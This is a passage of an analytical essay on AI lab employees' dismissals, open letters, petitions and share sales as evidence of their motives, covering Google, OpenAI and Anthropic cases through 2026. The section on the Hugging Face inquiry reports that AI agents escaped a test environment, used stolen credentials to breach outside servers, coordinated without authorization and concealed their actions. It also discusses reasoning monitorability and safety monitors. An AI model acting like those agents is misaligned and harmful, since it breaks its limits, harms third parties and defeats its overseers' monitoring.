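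Within days, employees who had organized earlier protests at Google published a petition. It was eventually signed by 2,695 Google employees, about 2 percent of Alphabet's workforce, and 4,302 outside supporters. The signers asked Google's research managers to explain to the ethics team how they had decided to reject the paper, to explain the decision to the public, and to commit to research integrity and academic freedom. Their demands suited a disputed case because an employee could want an explanation without knowing whose account was right. They did not ask for Gebru's reinstatement, although members of her team later did in a separate letter. The signers also had no obvious financial reason to support her.

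A week after Gebru's exit, Sundar Pichai apologized that it had led some employees to question their place at Google, and he promised a review. Google finished the review in February 2021 and changed several procedures, including how it handles sensitive departures, but did not publish the findings. The petitioners therefore helped bring about a review but did not get the public explanation they had asked for.

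### Margaret Mitchell's files

Google dismissed Mitchell on the day it announced the results of that review, about a month after locking her out of its systems. The company said she had broken its code of conduct and security policies by taking confidential business documents and private data about other employees. According to press reports at the time, she had used a script to search her messages for examples of how Google had mistreated Gebru. Mitchell said she had tried to raise concerns about race and gender inequity and about Gebru's dismissal.

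Both accounts could be true. Most large companies forbid employees to copy confidential files to outside accounts, whatever the purpose. Google's security logs should show which files Mitchell copied and where she sent them, but not whether Google would have dismissed a manager for copying the same files to finish work at home.

Employees who expect a dispute with their employer need records to support their side, but collecting those records can give the employer a valid reason for dismissal. Mitchell knew what had happened to Gebru, so she had good reason to look for evidence and to expect that Google would be watching her.

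### Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo

In April 2024, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of its Superalignment team, and Pavel Izmailov, who had spent part of his time on the team. The Information's *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* first reported the dismissals. Silicon UK reported that they followed an internal investigation, but it was not clear what information the two men had supposedly leaked. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* also mentions an internal power struggle, since Aschenbrenner was an ally of Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to remove Sam Altman five months earlier.

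Aschenbrenner gave his side that June in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. When Mowshowitz wrote it up, he noted that the details were true "at least according to Leopold". In outline, Aschenbrenner's account runs as follows:

1. In 2023 he wrote a memo arguing that OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop a foreign government from stealing its most important secrets.
2. After a serious security incident, he sent the memo to some of the directors. The company's human-resources staff then gave him a formal warning for doing so.
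3. Months later, OpenAI accused him of leaking. He had shared a brainstorming document about future safety and security measures with three outside researchers, after checking it for sensitive material. He said colleagues often did the same.
4. A company lawyer also questioned him about his views on AI and about whether he and his team were loyal to the company.
5. When OpenAI dismissed him, he was told that the memo was the reason he had not received just another warning.

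OpenAI said that the concerns he had raised did not lead to his departure, and that it disagreed with many of his claims about its work.

The formal warning, a record of the final meeting, and the brainstorming document could test this, and OpenAI should have all three. If the warning says what Aschenbrenner claims, it would be a serious problem for OpenAI's governance even if the leak was the true cause of his dismissal. Directors are supposed to supervise executives, and they can't do that well if employees get into trouble for telling them about a security weakness.

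The brainstorming document is harder to judge. Aschenbrenner said the company objected to a line about planning for human-level AI by 2027 or 2028, which he did not consider secret. An outsider who read the document could assess how sensitive it was, but would also need to know what other researchers had sent outside the company without getting into trouble.

### The Hugging Face inquiry

OpenAI's dismissal of Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni two years later raised many of the same questions. The dismissals followed an incident that OpenAI made public in July 2026. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), a swarm of the company's AI agents, systems that can carry out long tasks on their own, had escaped from a testing environment. They used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI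 models and data, to get information they needed for a task. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that agents had also communicated with each other without authorization and tried to hide what they had done.

OpenAI let outside researchers examine its internal records of the attack. They came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risk of people losing control of AI, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Their report, published in late August, described how large the attack was and how badly the agents had behaved, though they called their investigation "brief".

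Korbak and Balesni both worked on the inquiry, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR. Both also worked on monitorability. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, which lets people check it for signs of deception or other misbehavior. Korbak had investigated why monitorability dropped in OpenAI's Astra models, and Balesni was trying to get rival companies to commit to keeping their models' reasoning readable. Wang had helped lead the company's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. She also coined the term "pacing", later the theme of the "Pacing the Frontier" petition.

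The Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals on October 1. Its first version named nobody, and it later added the three researchers' names, which it got from anonymous sources, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026). The researchers say they did not tell the media themselves.

### The letter and its three recommendations

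On October 8 the three published a four-page letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council, which they said held oversight responsibility for safety. They made three recommendations:

1. OpenAI should keep the promise that Altman made on September 12 to give independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and should not use the dismissals as an excuse to end its work with METR.
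2. It should preserve the monitorability of its most capable models. As long as companies depend on monitoring for safety, they should not go ahead with developments that make it harder.
3. It should support open discussion between its safety researchers and outside experts, and set out clearly how employees may work with external organizations.

OpenAI replied the next day that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It said it agreed with the recommendations and was still committed to bringing in outside evaluators. The company also gave NPR an internal memo in which an unnamed research leader told staff, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

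OpenAI has not published details of any violation, so most of what is known about the individual cases comes from what the researchers say they were told.

| Person | Reason given, by their account | Their answer | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that were still being written | Dated versions of the policies; METR's copies of his messages |
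| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organizations | He never shared company intellectual property, removed sensitive details and kept his managers informed | The materials he shared; messages to and from his managers |
| Wang | Opening an executive's email | She had received access for recruiting, had asked for its removal, and reported the mistake within minutes | IT requests; access logs; her message to the executive |

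Korbak said that nobody gave him the reason in writing or told him what he had said or when. Forlini reported that the head of safety told Korbak the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard took his badge and walked him out. OpenAI's general description of the case is more serious than the reasons the researchers say they heard. The company told NPR that all three had broken its policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. It also said that it had conducted a "thorough investigation" before the dismissals, according to CBS News.

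### Explanations that fit the evidence

The three researchers may have seriously mishandled information. They had access to records of a major security breach, and Korbak and Balesni were in frequent contact with outsiders. OpenAI would then have had good reason to dismiss them and to say little about it, since a detailed account could expose the same information or invite a lawsuit. The researchers' denials are also narrow. In their letter, Korbak and colleagues wrote that he "made every effort" to follow policies that OpenAI was developing "in real time". Someone could write that truthfully after breaking a rule by accident.

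Another possibility is that the stated reason was a pretext, as Balesni claims, and that OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. All three had pressed for measures that could slow OpenAI down, such as outside audits, limits on models that people can't monitor, and slower development. But hundreds of OpenAI employees had signed the July petition, so support for a slower pace can't by itself explain why the company chose these three.

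A less dramatic explanation is that OpenAI was looking for a leak and found other violations. On September 1, The Information had published an article about the technique behind the Astra model. The researchers denied being its source, which suggests that people at OpenAI suspected them. An investigator who searches accounts and messages for a leak may well come across an opened email or an unapproved conversation that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. If that is what happened, OpenAI's claim that it found violations and the researchers' claim that they behaved like everyone else could both be honest.

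A report from later in October fits this explanation, though it also fits the others. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, OpenAI had reportedly checked the three researchers' personal phones and found that they had turned on disappearing messages in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood. Many people who work on security habitually use that setting, so it is weak evidence that the three had something to hide. It also removed messages that might have cleared them, so they may have been hurt by keeping too few records, whereas Mitchell got into trouble for copying records.

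METR knows what Korbak sent and could resolve part of the disagreement, but it declined to comment to NPR. Outsiders can infer very little from its silence, because the nonprofit depends on OpenAI for access to models and records and so has reason to stay out of a personnel dispute whichever side is right.

OpenAI kept working with METR, and in mid-November listed it among its outside assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. This is only weak evidence against the idea that the company dismissed the three to get rid of METR. The letter had by then made it embarrassing to drop the group, so the researchers' warning may have helped to prevent that.

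### How colleagues and politicians reacted

There is little public evidence of how the remaining staff reacted. Forlini described debate and continued controversy among OpenAI employees, which apparently led the three to write their letter. They wrote that former colleagues had become afraid to speak and to work in ways that had been normal a week earlier. Wang called on employees to "take a stand now". The three ended their letter with "OpenAI is nothing without its people", a sentence that hundreds of employees had posted in November 2023 to support Altman.

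Outsiders took sides before they had much information. Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* (2026), published the day the news broke, quoted a campaigner who accused Altman of "firing the very people hired to keep us safe". The researchers had not yet spoken publicly.

The term "whistleblower" doesn't fit the three well. They say they were doing work the company had assigned them, with people it had invited in, and weren't reporting wrongdoing. California's SB 53 would give that kind of contact little protection, since nonprofits aren't among the recipients it covers.

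Twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar wrote to Altman on October 29 about the "apparent whistleblowers". They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissing them. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. The letter contained 11 sets of questions, with answers due by November 13, but individual members of Congress can't force a company to answer.

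The representatives also cited a New York Times report that two employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face breach, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. Executives had answered that the tests needed to move fast so that the models could ship on time. OpenAI has since said that its new monitors flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead when it ran them on a replay of the incident. The two employees were evidently right that better monitoring mattered. Their warning is much better evidence about OpenAI's safety practices than anything in the dispute over the dismissals, because it can be checked against later events.

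### The comparison that outsiders can't make

Even if OpenAI published the three personnel files, outsiders would still lack the most useful evidence. To tell whether a company punished someone for speaking, they need to know how it treated employees who broke the same rule but had not criticized it.

Suppose that 40 researchers at a lab sent unfinished work to outside experts without formal approval, and that ten of them had openly criticized the lab's safety practices. The lab dismissed three of the 40, all of them critics. If the 40 cases were equally serious, this would be strong evidence of retaliation, because the chance of choosing only critics when picking three people at random is about 1 in 82.

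But suppose only five of the 40 had sent anything truly secret, and four of those five were critics. If the lab chose three of the five at random for dismissal, there would be a 40 percent chance that all three were critics, so the same result would prove almost nothing. In both cases, the public sees three dismissed critics and can't tell how many others did the same thing or how serious it was.

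The second version is plausible. Safety researchers talk to outside experts more than most employees do, so they have more chances to break a confidentiality rule. They are also more likely to criticize the company. We would therefore expect safety staff to make up an unusually large share of people dismissed over leaks, even at a fair company. Press coverage makes that share look larger still, because the national news rarely reports on engineers who lose their jobs for leaking product plans.

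To make a comparison, the House Democrats would need to ask not only about other dismissals but also how many employees had shared similar information and kept their jobs. A member of OpenAI's safety committee could ask for those cases in confidence and check whether managers had ever told staff that such sharing was acceptable. A court could order a company to produce similar records if a former employee sued, as Devin Kim has done against xAI, though many American employment contracts send such disputes to private arbitration.

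Gebru's colleagues came closer to making the comparison than anyone in the later cases, because they knew from experience how Google usually reviewed papers. Often only colleagues can provide such evidence, and a disputed dismissal may make them reluctant to.

### Fear spreads whatever the cause

An employee who sees a colleague dismissed has to guess what it means for their own work. Suppose a researcher has $2 million in unvested shares and used to think that talking to an outside evaluator carried a 1 in 1,000 risk of dismissal. The expected loss was $2,000. If the researcher now puts the risk at 1 in 50, the expected loss is $40,000, and a call to an evaluator that seemed routine in September no longer seems worth making. The calculation depends only on what the researcher believes, so it is the same whether or not OpenAI's three former employees did anything wrong.

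A chilling effect, in which employees become afraid to speak, can occur without a dismissal. Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that people at OpenAI who tried to publish research on the risks of highly capable AI had felt one, as the communications and lobbying staff gained more say over what was appropriate to publish. He was a critic describing a company he had left, and chilling effects are hard to confirm because people who are afraid to speak are unlikely to say so under their own names. The remaining sources are dismissed employees, who have an interest in claiming that fear is widespread, and managers, who have an interest in denying it.

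Dismissals for real leaks can also protect the frank internal discussion that confidentiality is meant to allow. OpenAI said it could not do its work "without a high degree of trust". But dismissals only have this benefit if employees know what the offense was. A researcher who talks to METR has no new reason to worry if a company says it dismissed someone for selling secrets to a competitor. If the company says only that people "mishandled sensitive information", every employee who handles such information has to wonder whether they could be dismissed too.

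OpenAI could therefore reduce the fear without disclosing anyone's personnel file. It could publish its rule on contact with outside safety groups, give examples of what employees may share, and say who can approve sharing and whether the rule existed before October. The three researchers asked for roughly this in their third recommendation, and OpenAI has said it agrees.

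## Letters asking governments to regulate AI

Employees who write to a government may be defying their employer or helping it lobby, and their signatures mean little unless the reader knows which. Some signers of a 2024 letter supporting a California safety bill worked for companies that were trying to defeat the bill. Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni signed the "Pacing the Frontier" petition about two months before OpenAI dismissed them, but OpenAI endorsed that petition, and its chief scientist and chief research officer also signed it.

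### The 2024 letter for SB 1047

SB 1047 would have required companies to run safety tests on models that cost more than $100 million to train, according to *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024). It would also have protected employees who spoke up about risks. Both houses of the legislature had passed it by September 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom had until the end of the month to sign or veto it.

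On September 9, about 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta published a statement supporting the bill. They wrote that the most powerful models "may soon pose severe risks", such as making biological weapons easier to obtain. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) also quotes them as calling it "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test for such harms.

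The companies disagreed about the bill. OpenAI opposed it, telling State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, that the company supported his intent but thought the federal government should manage national-security risks, according to DailyAI's *Whistleblowers criticize OpenAI’s opposition to AI safety bill*. Google and Meta also opposed it, and The Markup (2024) reported that their long letters to lawmakers contained little about the whistleblower protections. Anthropic asked for amendments and later judged the bill good on balance. Elon Musk, who ran xAI, supported it.

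Signing was risky for some employees and safe for others. Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* cites a San Francisco Standard count in which 37 of the first 113 signers worked for companies opposing the bill, including 19 at Google DeepMind. The other 76 had left those companies or worked somewhere that didn't oppose it. Chris Olah, an Anthropic co-founder, risked very little by agreeing with his own company. Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders had already left OpenAI and written to Newsom in August, in *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (2024).

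The 37 are the most informative signers because they publicly contradicted their employers on a bill that was weeks from a decision. The bill's whistleblower protections would have covered people like them, but an employee who wanted only those protections could have let others ask for them.

Nineteen signatories is a small number for Google DeepMind, where roughly 200 employees had signed an internal letter against military contracts four months earlier. Perhaps fewer of them cared about SB 1047, or perhaps many agreed with it but didn't want to oppose Google in public. The two counts aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

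Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected to choosing which models to regulate by their cost and computing power, since smaller models could also be dangerous. The employees had special knowledge of whether labs could test their models, but knew much less about which models a law should cover. They were also a small part of the campaign. More than 4,000 supporters called the governor's office that month, while OpenAI, Meta and several members of Congress urged a veto, according to Bloomberg Government's *Vetoed California AI Bill Renews Pressure for Congress to Act* (2024).

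A year later Newsom signed SB 53, Wiener's narrower bill, which protects some whistleblowers. Wiener had put similar protections in SB 1047 before the employees wrote their 2024 letter, so the letter can't have been the source of the idea, though it may have helped keep it under consideration.

### The single request in "Pacing the Frontier"

The letter "Pacing the Frontier," published on July 28, 2026, says that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. It adds that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

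*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) makes one request, that the US government support international work on the technology and rules that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Such tools might include a way to check that a rival has slowed down.

The petition's signers didn't ask any company to slow down or pause. They also didn't name a law or agency, or say how to decide when a slowdown should begin. This makes the petition very different from the SB 1047 letter, whose signers supported a finished bill with specific duties that their employers could object to.

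The nonprofits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI helped organize the statement, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Encode, then called Encode Justice, had also campaigned for SB 1047. It protested the bill's veto with the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Economic Security California Action in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024).

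Executives signed alongside their staff:

- **Anthropic:** Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his co-founders Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Benjamin Mann and Chris Olah.
- **OpenAI:** Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, and Mark Chen, the chief research officer.
- **Google DeepMind:** Jasjeet Sekhon, the chief strategy officer, and Anca Dragan, who leads work on AI safety and alignment.
- **Meta:** Shengjia Zhao, the AI division's chief scientist.

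John Schulman, by then chief scientist of the startup Thinking Machines, also signed. Ilya Sutskever was on the list by August 2, when *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) gave the total as 1,324.

### What share of each company signed

The GitHub user akrolsmir saved a copy of the list on the first day. That copy, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 1,134 signers, 867 named and 267 anonymous. The AI researcher Andrew Trask estimated each company's share that evening, and Zvi Mowshowitz published the figures in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The anonymous shares below are approximate because they come from counting entries in the saved copy.

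| Company | Signers in the saved copy | Anonymous | Trask's estimate | Company's first response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 24% | 546 of 5,567, or 9.8% | Endorsed the petition |
| OpenAI | 330 | 18% | 350 of 10,473, or 3.3% | Endorsed the petition |
| Google and DeepMind | 191 | 35% | 199 of 10,219, or 1.9% | No immediate comment |
| Meta | 62 | 18% | – | Declined to comment |

Trask's percentages are less precise than their decimal places suggest because he took the headcounts from LinkedIn. Some profiles belong to contractors or to former employees who haven't updated them, and some employees have no profile. If OpenAI actually had 8,000 employees, for example, 350 signers would be 4.4 percent of them.

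He counted signers by searching the petition's web page for each company's name. This may have counted some people twice, because the search also finds names in the comments. Double counting could explain part of the gap between his figures and those in the saved copy, though more people were also signing through the day.

The choice of denominator matters most for Google. The headcount of 10,219 presumably covers DeepMind and perhaps some related staff, but not all of Alphabet, which employs nearly 200,000 people. The 199 signers would be about 0.1 percent of that larger workforce. But the petition lists their employer as "Google", and they include a security executive at Google Cloud and many software engineers who may never have worked at DeepMind. If half of the 199 worked elsewhere in the company, the share of DeepMind staff who signed would be about 1 percent.

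The best denominator also depends on the question. A measure of what the people who build the models think would exclude sales staff and recruiters, some of whom signed. If 3,500 of OpenAI's employees were researchers and engineers, and 300 of the 350 signers were among them, the share would be 8.6 percent. Mowshowitz thought the organizers had concentrated on senior people, and far more than 4 percent of the best-known people did sign. The most useful number for estimating support would be how many employees ignored an invitation to sign, which isn't public.

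About 97 percent of OpenAI's staff signed the 2023 letter supporting Sam Altman, while about 3 percent signed "Pacing the Frontier". The other 97 percent did not necessarily oppose it. In 2023 the company seemed about to collapse, and everyone knew about the letter within hours. In 2026 an employee might not have signed because they were busy or hadn't heard of the petition, and nobody would have noticed that their name was missing.

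### Signing with the employer's approval

OpenAI and Anthropic both backed the petition within about a day. Anthropic said its own research pointed to the need for such tools, while OpenAI said AI development might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it. On July 29, Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. OpenAI's managers must have known about the text before it appeared.

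Signing carried about as little risk as a public statement can at these two companies, so a signature there is weak evidence of conviction. An Anthropic employee could have signed to please Amodei. That may partly explain why Anthropic's share was three times OpenAI's, but people worried about AI have also long been more likely to choose Anthropic. The gap therefore doesn't show whether employees signed out of loyalty or concern about safety.

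Signing was a little harder at Meta. On the day Meta's chief scientist signed, Mark Zuckerberg complained that rival labs' discussion of AI was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The 62 Meta employees on the first day's list signed without their company's endorsement, so each of their signatures is probably better evidence of conviction than one from Anthropic.

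The share of employees who signed anonymously didn't closely follow their companies' positions on the petition. Google, which hadn't endorsed it, had the highest share, but Meta's was about the same as OpenAI's, and Anthropic's was higher than either. Some employees may have withheld their names out of fear of their employer, but others may have only wanted to avoid abuse from strangers online.

Seventy of the first 1,134 signers publicly explained why they signed, and several went well beyond what their employers had endorsed. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, wrote that the world might soon urgently want "an indefinite ban on AI development". Swante Scholz of Google worried that "my company is contributing to AI race dynamics". Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, a manager at Anthropic, called building machines smarter than humans without knowing how to control them "insane and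 suicidal".

A communications department would not have written these sentences, so the commenters were evidently expressing their own views. But they are only 6 percent of the signers and probably feel more strongly than the rest.

A few commenters also reported what they had seen at work. Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining at Anthropic, wrote that models do more of the work every month, including designing and analyzing experiments. Alex Cloud, also at Anthropic, no longer writes code and instead gives Claude instructions to run experiments. These statements are evidence for the petition's central premise, and a government could check them, by asking the company for records, much more easily than it could check a forecast of catastrophe from the same people.

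### How the signers disagree

Signers differed on whether they wanted a slowdown soon. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had talked to many of them and said that "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). That is true of some, such as Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic, who wrote that he didn't believe the current pace was dangerous yet and only wanted the option to slow down. But David Clyde, who works on pretraining at OpenAI, was afraid of every path he could see without "a near-future negotiated slowdown".

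They also disagreed about who should act. Schulman wanted labs to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic thought voluntary commitments were inadequate and asked for immediate binding regulation. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI called his own signature "a bit of a conflicted endorsement" because he distrusted what any government might do with such powerful technology. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines warned that many proposals for a pause would put control of AI in a few hands.

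They also disagree about China. Alex Zhao of OpenAI considered an arms race with China a much larger threat than rivalry among American labs. Michael Thiessen of Google wrote that China had shown a desire to collaborate and that the US should take up the offer. Dylan Moore, who works on robotics at OpenAI, wanted the US to keep its lead and not slow down while competitors advanced.

Danny Sawyer of Google signed without supporting a slowdown. He thought deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but reasoned that if governments were going to attempt it anyway, they should plan it carefully and not improvise during a crisis. Another signatory, Jacob Coxon, was at Anthropic when he signed, and resigned in protest six weeks later.

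The petition is good evidence that over a thousand people in the industry wanted governments to prepare, but it is a poor guide to how many of them wanted a slowdown in 2026.

### Whether the text is too soft

Nate Soares runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers think superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone if built with present methods. In a critique that Mowshowitz quotes, he was glad the statement existed but called it "softpedaling". He compared it to engineers jointly announcing that a bridge "could help create dramatically better commutes" while they disagree about whether it will collapse.

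Soares most harshly criticized the words "To realize AI's potential", which he thought presented AI as a good thing that only needs a little extra care. He found "address emerging risks" stronger but ambiguous, because the public could take it to mean labs' existing security failures, while some signers meant the end of humanity. He also thought security measures and oversight would be useless against machines that keep making themselves smarter. He would have preferred to say that society may need the option to stop before automated research gets out of control.

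Mowshowitz agreed with that last wording but thought including the word "stop" would have lost many signers. He thought the vagueness was deliberate and correct, because people who disagree about how large the danger is can still support the same preparations. He also disputed Soares's reading of the security measures, which may have been meant as necessary but not sufficient.

Both are right about different uses of the petition. Vague wording helped show politicians that scientists at rival companies could agree on something, but it hid from the public how dangerous those scientists think AI is. A blunter statement with fewer signatories would have been more informative about the danger, and Leo Gao of OpenAI, who wrote of a "deadly race", would presumably have signed it.

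### Whether the companies gain

Other critics doubted the companies' motives. According to The Next Web, critics often accuse leading AI firms of wanting rules that keep smaller competitors out. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, objected to the chief executives' position, saying, "It is their company. They could just stop."

The usual reply to Sinofsky is that a lab that stops alone loses ground to less careful rivals and makes nobody safer. Steven Adler, a safety researcher who had left OpenAI, made this argument in January 2025, warning that others "can still cut corners to catch up, maybe disastrously" (Fortune, 2025). He no longer had a job at OpenAI to protect, so the argument isn't just an excuse that companies invented for the petition.

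This reply, however, is much stronger against a long pause than a short one. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused parts of its frontier-model development on its own after the Hugging Face breach, so a lab can evidently stop some work for a while.

The charge about keeping competitors out also has some merit, because a slowdown that applied to everyone would let the leading labs keep their positions. Amodei later wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". An Anthropic employee with shares could therefore support a coordinated slowdown without expecting to lose much.

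OpenAI, Google and Meta fought SB 1047, a 2024 bill with expensive safety requirements, which suggests that they did not regard regulation mainly as a way to hold back smaller rivals. Their view of the danger may have changed by 2026, but the request in "Pacing the Frontier" was also far less demanding than the bill, and OpenAI could endorse it without accepting any duty.

OpenAI also signed a letter defending open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Microsoft led the letter in July 2026, and 235 companies had signed by early August, Willison reported. A company that only wanted to shut out competitors would be very unlikely to sign it. The charge of self-interest is more plausible for particular rules than for the petition, and it can be tested once a bill specifies which companies must do what.

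### What followed by December 2026

The government was already acting on AI before the petition. President Trump had signed an executive order on June 2 that led to a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models. The administration had also made Anthropic suspend two models for several weeks and delayed OpenAI's full release of GPT-5.6, according to Nolan. The signers referred to this when they asked Washington to build on "work already underway". On September 9, advocates were still asking Trump to publish the framework in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026).

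On September 4, three state lawmakers, including Wiener, asked the labs to immediately set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework." Their letter describes coordinated pacing as probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe (New York State Assembly, 2026). According to the accompanying release, they were responding to new findings about the Hugging Face breach and to OpenAI's announcement that GPT-6 Astra had reached its "critical" threshold for cybersecurity risk (California State Senate, 2026).

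Eight days later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for labs to improve their models more slowly. He linked to the petition and borrowed its phrase, but he said he had changed his mind because AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer and because the Hugging Face agents had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective". He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Leaders of other large AI companies soon backed his call (Gibson, 2026, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*).

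Anthropic gave six METR staff that access in October, and OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors in November. That month, Amodei proposed federal legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that would require risk assessments and let the government block risky training. He still opposed a general pause. The US government does not appear to have started the international effort that the signers requested.

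The order of these events doesn't show that the petition caused the later ones. The Hugging Face disclosure came a week before the petition, and on June 4 Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated way to pause. Both could have caused the petition and the later policies. The promise of embedded evaluators also goes beyond the petition, whose signers asked for tools from a government and nothing from their employers.

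The petition also had less leverage than the letter for Altman. OpenAI's employees could threaten their directors with mass resignation, but they had nothing comparable to threaten the White House with. The petition's most likely effect was to show lab leaders that calling for a slowdown would not isolate them. Schulman had signed partly to create this kind of "common knowledge", and the rapid support for Amodei in September fits his explanation.

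Dated drafts would be much better evidence than the order of events. If Anthropic was already planning before July 28 to bring in embedded evaluators, the petition didn't give it the idea. If managers started work on the plan in August and cited the number of signers, the employees probably influenced it.

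## Share sales and political donations

Most employees gave up nothing by signing "Pacing the Frontier." Decisions about money can be better evidence of motive, because someone who gives away $200,000 or keeps shares they could have sold loses money if they are wrong. Since 2024, employees of OpenAI and Anthropic have sold billions of dollars of stock, and a few have spent heavily to support politicians whom OpenAI's president was helping to defeat.

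### Who has been able to sell

*AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026) reports that early employees and investors at OpenAI and Anthropic sold an estimated $14 billion of shares in the five years to June 2026. OpenAI had held at least eight sales by then. Anthropic held its first in May 2025, after investors valued it at $58 billion, and another in early 2026. The table covers the largest sales since 2024.

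| Sale | Valuation | Amount sold | Who could sell | Limit per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, late 2024 | $157 billion | About $1.5 billion | Current and former staff, after two years | $10 million, with less assured to former staff |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | $500 billion | $6.6 billion | Current and former staff, after two years | $30 million |
| Anthropic, early 2026 | $350 billion | Less than $6 billion | Current and former staff with a year's service | None reported |
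| OpenAI, August 2026 | $852 billion | About $7 billion | Current and former staff | None reported |

More than 600 people took part in OpenAI's October 2025 share sale, and about 75 of them sold the $30 million maximum, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's internal share sale minted roughly 75 multimillionaires*. Those 75 received about $2.25 billion, about a third of the $6.6 billion total, and the rest averaged roughly $8 million. The Decoder says OpenAI had tripled the limit because investors requested it, while Moneywise's *600 OpenAI employees scored $6.6 billion in a single day* says the old limit had frustrated top researchers. Fortune (2025) noted that a sale could also help persuade staff to turn down Meta's nine-figure offers.

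Employees have tended to sell less than they could. OpenAI had authorized sales of up to $10.3 billion in October 2025, but staff sold only about two-thirds of that, Sharecast News (2025) reported. Anthropic's sale fell short of the $6 billion that investors wanted because employees held on to shares ahead of the stock-market listing, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in Ben's Bites' *Anthropic completes an employee tender offer at a $350B valuation*. By April, investors were offering to value Anthropic at about $800 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Draws Investor Offers at Over $800 Billion Value* (2026). At that valuation, shares sold for $1 million in February would have been worth about twice as much.

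Keeping shares is decent evidence that an employee expects the company to do well financially. It is much weaker evidence that the employee considers the company safe, since a researcher could believe that a lab will make a lot of money for several years and then lose control of its models.

In August 2026, OpenAI bought employees' shares itself instead of bringing in outside investors as it had before, according to 金融界's *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026). A critic who wanted cash that month therefore had to sell to the company they were criticizing. After a public listing, employees can sell to other buyers once any lock-up expires, but they can also see every day how much a scandal is costing them. Insider-trading law forbids selling based on important information that the company hasn't published, so a researcher who knows of a serious hidden failing may have to wait until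 the news is out and the price has dropped.

### An invented example: one fall in value, two employees

Suppose Ana and Ben each own vested OpenAI shares worth $8 million at the August 2026 price and have no other savings. Ana keeps all of hers. Ben sells three-quarters of his in the buyback and puts the $6 million in the bank. By November, OpenAI was reportedly raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). The table shows each person's wealth at that valuation and at two lower ones, ignoring tax and the issue of new shares.

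| OpenAI's valuation | Ana, who sold nothing | Ben, who sold three-quarters |
|---|---|---|
| $852 billion (August 2026) | $8.0 million | $8.0 million |
| $1.25 trillion (November 2026) | $11.7 million | $8.9 million |
| $500 billion (a fall to the October 2025 level) | $4.7 million | $7.2 million |
| Zero | Nothing | $6.0 million |

A fall from $1.25 trillion to $500 billion would cost Ana $7 million, or 60 percent of her wealth. It would cost Ben about $1.8 million, or 20 percent. OpenAI already cut its fundraising target by $10 billion in October 2026, after some investors reduced their commitments during a sell-off in AI stocks, according to *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back* (Dina, 2026).

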